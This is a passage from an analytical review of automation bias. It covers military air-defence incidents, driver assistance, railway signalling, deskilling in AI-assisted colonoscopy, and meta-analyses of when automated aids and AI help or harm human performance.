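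Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, which meant the system could fire unless a person stopped it. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required human approval, and a person approved an attack on a wrongly identified track.

None of this shows that crews would have done better without automatic classification. The Army preferred the automatic mode because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide, and a crew working by hand might have missed real missiles.

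According to the US Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot's engagements were friendly-fire incidents. That matches two friendly aircraft out of 11 targets, if the other nine were the eight Iraqi missiles that Patriot shot down and a possible ninth. But 18% is not a misuse rate, because it leaves out every friendly aircraft that a crew correctly left alone. It also depends on how common real threats were, as with the engine alarm described earlier.

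### The USS *Vincennes*

In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the US Navy ship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship carried AEGIS, an air-defence system with functions much like Patriot's. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence reports had suggested an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

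AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, which seemed to justify firing at it.

This was under-reliance, but the cause is less clear. The 2024 report says that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, while Kahn and colleagues say in their later paper on West Point cadets that the crew rejected it. Both are secondary accounts, and they describe different failures. Better evidence of AEGIS's accuracy might have helped if the crew distrusted it, but if they misread it, they needed a clearer display or more time. Some participants in Manzey's experiments likewise looked at a reading without taking it in. The crew may also have expected an attack so strongly that they interpreted everything else to fit that expectation.

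The 2024 report attributes part of the contrast between the two cases to organisational culture, arguing that the Army biased crews toward trusting Patriot while the Navy biased them toward human judgement. Its evidence about the Navy includes a training manual that warns of faulty IFF equipment. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shooting, so it can't establish what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. It also instructs sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get a correct IFF response, which is much the same conclusion the Patriot crew drew when the Tornado didn't respond.

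Training operators to be more sceptical of automation might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made the *Vincennes* crew even less likely to believe a correct display. Two accidents can't show whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common.

Investigators have many more cases involving cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined nearly 1,000 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance software was reportedly in use. In its initial investigations, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. It also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These findings support the view that over-reliance contributes to deaths. They don't show whether drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it, which would require comparing crash rates over similar journeys.

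### Recent reports about military AI

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. Commanders believed the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Keating's account of the CNN story, that belief came from an "entirely false" report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one source thought the incident had "almost started a war".

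Keating describes this as an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but that is an inference, because how the analyst used the AI is not public. The analyst may have over-relied on the AI by accepting a false answer without checking it, or may have checked the answer against records that were wrong, or misread a correct answer. How the error was discovered is not public either, so outsiders can't tell whether a routine check caught it or the military was lucky.

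It is also unclear whether an analyst without AI would have avoided the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

There is a similar dispute over Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues, in the West Point paper, say that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If commanders knowingly accepted an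 error rate, the resulting mistakes came from policy, and making operators less trusting would not address the cause.

### Railway signallers at work

Observing people on an ordinary day avoids the problem of studying only disasters. For *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a researcher watched 21 experienced British railway signallers for 90 minutes at a time and recorded every five seconds what they were doing. The researcher observed three of them twice.

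The signallers supervised Automated Route Setting, software that sets train routes from the timetable and decides which late train should go first. It doesn't show which route it will set next. Signallers can switch it off, but they more often let it run and step in when they want a different decision.

On average, signallers spent 48% of their time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. These shares varied widely, even between people at the same workstation at the same time of day. Nobody left a workstation for more than three minutes.

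Afterward, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about the software. Balfe and colleagues compared the people who intervened most at each workstation with those who intervened least. The eight low interveners trusted the software more than the five high interveners did, and agreed more strongly that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly, perhaps because the signallers largely agreed about it. Everyone thought it worked well in normal conditions, and most thought it handled disruption badly.

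Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse, but a signaller may intervene because the software is about to make a poor choice. The researchers did not assess whether the interventions reduced delays or caused them, so it is unclear from the study which group relied on the software more appropriately. The signallers rated their own understanding of the software, which nobody tested. Some may have felt they understood it because they rarely looked closely at what it did. Signallers who spent more time on other things also had more faith in the software's decisions when they were unsure about them, which could be a sign of complacency.

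The link itself is also uncertain. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, Balfe and colleagues made 57 comparisons. Nine were statistically significant, when about three would be expected by chance. But people tend to answer similar statements in similar ways, so a chance difference could show up several times. One signaller also intervened far more on one day than on another, although the same workstation was running smoothly both times, so a 90-minute visit may be a poor guide to someone's usual habits.

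The result still differs from the one for the US Army aviators, whose trust did not predict how they used automation. The signallers had at least five years' experience with their software, while the aviators had about 20 minutes with theirs. Trust may predict use better once people have had time to learn what a system does.

### Loss of unaided skill

Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails also appears in accident investigations. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes a US Army briefing on the Patriot shootings, which said that some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. However, the briefing blamed the focus of training, not automation itself.

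In 2009, ice crystals disrupted the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, says the crew followed inaccurate guidance from the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. According to Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report, they also failed to recognise a stall despite the computer's stall warnings, which came amid a flurry of other alerts. By these accounts, the crew both over-relied and under-relied on automation within minutes. But Rogelberg says the crew had not been trained effectively to fly by hand in those conditions, so they may never have had the skill.

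To show that an aid erodes skill, researchers need to measure people's unaided performance before and after they start using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI model that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

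The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
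| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. (Rogelberg's article wrongly gives 28.4% as the rate with AI.)

The choice of baseline determines whether the AI appears to have helped. Endoscopists using AI found growths in a share of procedures that was 2.9 percentage points higher than without it in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than before it was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI lowers unaided performance, randomised trials may exaggerate its benefit. Such trials often compare aided procedures with unaided ones by doctors who also use the AI.

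### Objections to the Polish study

Every centre introduced the AI at about the same time, so the study had no group without AI to show the effects of other changes. Workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking.

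The patients also differed after the AI arrived. More of them were men, which should have raised detection, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were at least 60, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

Much of the fall came from the five female endoscopists, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The fall was also larger at the centres with the highest initial rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that those rates may have been unusually high and then returned to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so there is no sign in the study that endoscopists became worse at finding the more dangerous growths.

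Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Romańczyk's own guess, which he told Rogelberg, is that endoscopists may have become so used to looking for the AI's green box that they missed the cue when it was gone. The study did not collect data on the cause. If habit is the cause, detection should recover fairly quickly once doctors stop expecting the AI's help.

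van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who leave some of the searching to AI may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. That would help explain a fall in unaided detection, but the study didn't measure whether anything else improved. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

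### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The outcome was the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
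|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian results are evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but both studies are compatible with a smaller one.

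The Norwegian results are not a straightforward replication of the Polish ones, however. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, which could be the ones the Polish endoscopists missed. AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced group did benefit, but they were still learning, and improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

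Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in the Polish endoscopists' unaided performance may have been temporary. When their unaided work was measured, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less certain. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so endoscopists worked both with and without it over three years. Fifty-three endoscopists performed the 4,712 colonoscopies analysed, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Unaided detection kept improving among endoscopists who had started with high detection rates and did not change significantly among the others.

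Three years is long enough for experience to offset some loss of skill, and the study was not randomised. Endoscopists found invasive cancer in 31 patients without AI and 16 with it, although the researchers had matched the two groups. In his *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. He also says studies of skill loss have varied too much in length, participants and methods to allow a firm conclusion.

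Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Those records would show a decline in unaided performance, but not whether AI had caused it. Researchers could test that by introducing the AI at different hospitals on randomly chosen dates and comparing the hospitals that have it with those still waiting.

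## Reviews and pooled analyses

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who had both worked on the Illinois drone experiments, pooled results from many experiments to estimate how reliable an aid needs to be to be worth having. A single experiment can't show this for aids in general because it tests only a few aids on one set of tasks. Wickens and Dixon concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is likely to be worse than no aid.

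### Where the 70% figure comes from

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, describe how Wickens and Dixon reached the figure, then redo the analysis differently. Rein's team was advising the US Federal Aviation Administration on Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead.

Wickens and Dixon used only experiments in which participants could see the raw data and knew that the aid could be wrong. Each experiment also had to include an unaided baseline and enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability. Sixteen studies qualified, with 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance.

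Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 because one aid was significantly better or worse than another that itself differed from the baseline. A straight line fitted to these scores against the aid's reliability crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

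This scoring discards a lot of information. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants, so a large benefit in a small experiment can score 0 while a trivial one in a large experiment scores 1. Rein and colleagues instead measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They dropped seven of the original studies, mostly because these had no suitable unaided baseline for each aid, and added three others. Their 34 comparisons gave this line:

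d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The line crosses zero at 65%, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval is much wider, from 39% to 72%. The true interval is probably wider still, because the calculation treats the 34 comparisons as independent even though as many as six come from the same study. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

The evidence that aids do harm at all is also thin. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid, and the two were similar experiments from the Illinois group. One was a drone experiment and the other was the laboratory task with the joystick and gauge. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate.

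### Why it is not a constant

Aids of similar reliability had very different effects in the studies that Rein and colleagues pooled:

| Aided task | Reliability of the aid | Effect compared with no aid (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial visual search | 67% | +2.89 and +3.23 |
| Air traffic control, by certified controllers | 67% | +0.07 |
| Drone simulator | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Helicopter flight | 70% | 0.00 and +0.97 |
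| Baggage screening | 78% | +0.61 to +2.46 |

Some of this variation comes from how researchers calculate reliability. In one detection experiment, the aid caught 40% of events and gave false alerts on 3% of the occasions when nothing was wrong. Most of its alerts were false, but it counts as 95% reliable because events were rare and the aid was correctly silent most of the time. The drone simulator's 64%, by contrast, seems to leave out all the times when the aid was correctly silent.

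Rein and colleagues used results from tests of the Conflict Probe software on thousands of pairs of aircraft that came fairly near each other. When they counted its silence about pairs that were not in conflict as correct, its reliability was above 72%, the top of their confidence interval. When they did not count those silences, its reliability was below 39%, the bottom of the interval. The same software could therefore pass or fail the test, depending on how many uneventful cases the evaluators included.

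The break-even reliability also depends on the operator's own skill. It was about 66% for Holbrook's students, who were recalling a symbol from memory, but about 80% for Skitka's, who could read their gauges easily.

Workload probably matters too. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability made more difference to performance when people were busy. In the data from Rein and colleagues, all nine negative effects come from experiments in which the aided task was one of several and not the main one. When it was the participants' only task, every effect was positive. However, every aid in those single-task experiments was at least 67% reliable, so the experiments don't show whether a less reliable aid would have harmed performance.

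The pooled data don't show whether false alarms or misses do more harm. Aids with more false alarms seemed to help less, but that trend reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four extreme comparisons, and neither trend was statistically significant.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found an advantage for an alert that produced more false alarms than misses. Student pilots did a joystick task while watching a traffic display for possible collisions, with a scripted alert that was right about 75% of the time. In one experiment the alert made ten misses and ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft, and in another it made four misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the alert that made more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better on the joystick task. The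 Illinois gauge experiment had the opposite result. The two alert settings were tested in separate experiments, so something else may have contributed to the difference, but a single reliability figure leaves out information that a designer needs.

### Using aids that are not worth using

Wickens and Colcombe, citing the analysis by Wickens and Dixon among other work, report that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below a threshold, which they put at around 75%, even when ignoring it would give better results. A person who completely ignored a bad aid would do about as well as someone without one, apart from the distraction of its alerts.

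Operators may depend on a poor aid because they seldom find out how well they would have done alone. They may also do so because it frees time for other work, which could make their reliance sensible overall.

People also differ in how they respond to the same aid. The scripted aid in Schuler and Yang's surveillance drone experiment was above the estimated threshold. By the last quarter of the session, 15 or 16 of the 41 students were acting on more than 90% of alerts without looking at the photographs. About as many were acting on fewer than 10% of alerts without looking, because they checked the alerts or ignored them. Almost no students were near the average rate of 54%, so a threshold for the average operator may be a poor guide for choosing an aid for a particular operator.

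### Automation that does more of the job

The 70% estimate concerns aids that diagnose a situation. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to study the effects of automating more of the work. Automation at the lowest degree gathers or highlights information, while at higher degrees it interprets the information, then recommends an action, and finally carries it out.

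With more automation, people generally performed better in routine work and, to a lesser extent, had less workload. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse, and they were less aware of what was happening. These losses seemed most likely once automation went from interpreting information to choosing what to do. For a drone supervisor, this is the step from marking a vehicle as a possible threat to recommending a strike.

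The net effect of automated recommendations depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that recommendations raise accuracy by five percentage points in routine work and lower it by 40 points when the automation fails. Overall accuracy improves as long as the automation fails in fewer than one case in nine. But if a mistake during a failure can destroy an aircraft, the recommendations could still do more harm than good at one failure in a thousand cases.

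Onnasch and colleagues, like Wickens and Dixon, summarised effects by statistical significance, so their results are better evidence of the trade-off's direction than of its size. They also mainly compared more automation with less, which does not show when people would do better with none.

### People and AI together

Later pooled analyses cover trained AI models as well as simpler aids. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d but corrects for a bias in small samples.

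People with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. However, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The first comparison is the relevant one where a person must stay in charge. The second matters if an organisation could give the whole job to either the person or the AI.

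The average benefit does not mean that AI aids are generally safe to introduce. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people alone, which may mean that disappointing results went unpublished and that 0.64 is too high. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. An average over all cases can also hide serious harm when the AI is wrong, as it could in the nursing study.

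The experiments also differ from monitoring work. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. These experiments provide little evidence about failures that an operator overlooks because no alert sounded.

Where the person alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than both, beating the person by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. This seems to conflict with the idea of a reliability threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow advice. If so, even an aid that is less accurate than its user can help, provided the user has the time and information to judge each piece of advice, though the Illinois drone pilots often lacked the time.

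### A larger and newer analysis

In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find papers, extract the results and pool them. The analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI, and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

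The new analysis found that people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger, but it did not confirm a gain when the person was stronger. This fits the older view that a skilled operator has less to gain from an aid.

The earlier analysis found that explaining the AI's output made no significant difference, while the newer one found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. Neither result shows that explanations help people reject bad advice. In the experiments on drone supervision and intrusion alerts, explanations helped mostly by getting people to accept more good advice.

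In the newer analysis, gains were also larger when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a promising lead for drone supervision, where software could monitor the engine readings while the person searches the video. But these comparisons are exploratory. The experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

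Using AI agents for the review could introduce errors. A second AI model agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% after a full reading, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. The researchers made only small checks of their own. A bigger limitation for safety-critical work is that the average combines accuracy with outcomes such as speed and creative quality, so a gain of 0.53 doesn't show that people made fewer dangerous mistakes.

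*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to whether people learn from working with AI. If human–AI combinations did poorly because people learned too little, better feedback might improve their results without any change to the AI. However, drone supervisors may get little feedback at work.

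### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias "persists with new AI tools". The report reviews research for policymakers and had more than 100 expert contributors. It notes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. It does not pool results to estimate how common or harmful the bias is.

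Some of the evidence comes from studies of non-AI automation in aviation and other monitoring work, which found both omission and commission errors. Bengio and colleagues add newer studies of AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They also cite an experiment in which a chatbot writing assistant shifted users' opinions toward those it suggested.

The most detailed example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions attributed to AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude toward AI. The effect of effort fits the drone and cockpit experiments, in which people checked less when checking took time from other work. Making advice as easy to reject as to accept may therefore reduce over-reliance.

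This evidence supports the conclusion that people accept wrong advice from AI, but it doesn't establish that they do worse overall with AI than alone. Bengio and colleagues also say that unaided detection fell by 6% in the Polish colonoscopy study, but it fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

### From scripted aids to trained models

The older findings can reasonably be applied to trained models. An operator with other work to do has to decide whether to check an alert, and checking takes the same time whatever produced it. The same mistakes occur with both kinds of aid. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from a script, and Rosbach's pathologists abandoned right answers because of a trained model's wrong estimates. The similar averages for older AI and generative AI also suggest that the basic pattern does not depend on one technology. However,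 the 2024 analysis found that the type of AI affected how a person and an AI working together compared with the better of the two alone.

The numbers are less likely to carry over, because a trained model's mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose a model identifies vehicles correctly 97% of the time by day and 55% at night, and a tenth of its work is at night. Its overall reliability is about 93%, well above any estimate of the threshold, but it may be worse than no aid at night. If several drones run the same model, a camouflage pattern that causes one to misidentify a vehicle will probably cause the rest to do the same, and their agreement will wrongly look like confirmation.

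Clustered mistakes have the advantage that people can learn to expect them. A supervisor who knows that the model is poor at night can ignore it then and use it by day. Nobody can anticipate errors that a script scatters at random. So trained models could lead to more or less over-reliance than scripted aids of the same reliability. Researchers could measure the difference by giving one group a trained model's real output and another group the same number of errors shuffled among the cases.

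The plausibility of language models' mistakes is a clearer reason to expect more over-reliance. Wickens and Colcombe note that people's dependence on an aid varies with how obvious its errors are. A false engine alarm is obvious to anyone who reads the gauge, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. The results of the drone intrusion experiment also suggest that plausible errors increase over-reliance. Misuse rates measured with simple scripted alerts could therefore be too low for language-model advisers.

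Model updates create a problem that most experiments leave out. Suppose a new version raises overall accuracy from 90% to 93%, but its accuracy on vehicles under trees falls from 95% to 70%. Supervisors who had learned that they could safely skip checking those vehicles would now accept many more mistakes. The large, frequent changes in reliability in the 1993 cockpit simulation kept people alert, but a single update after a year of steady performance might go unnoticed. An organisation would need to retest its operators with the new version, including on the kinds of case they had stopped checking.
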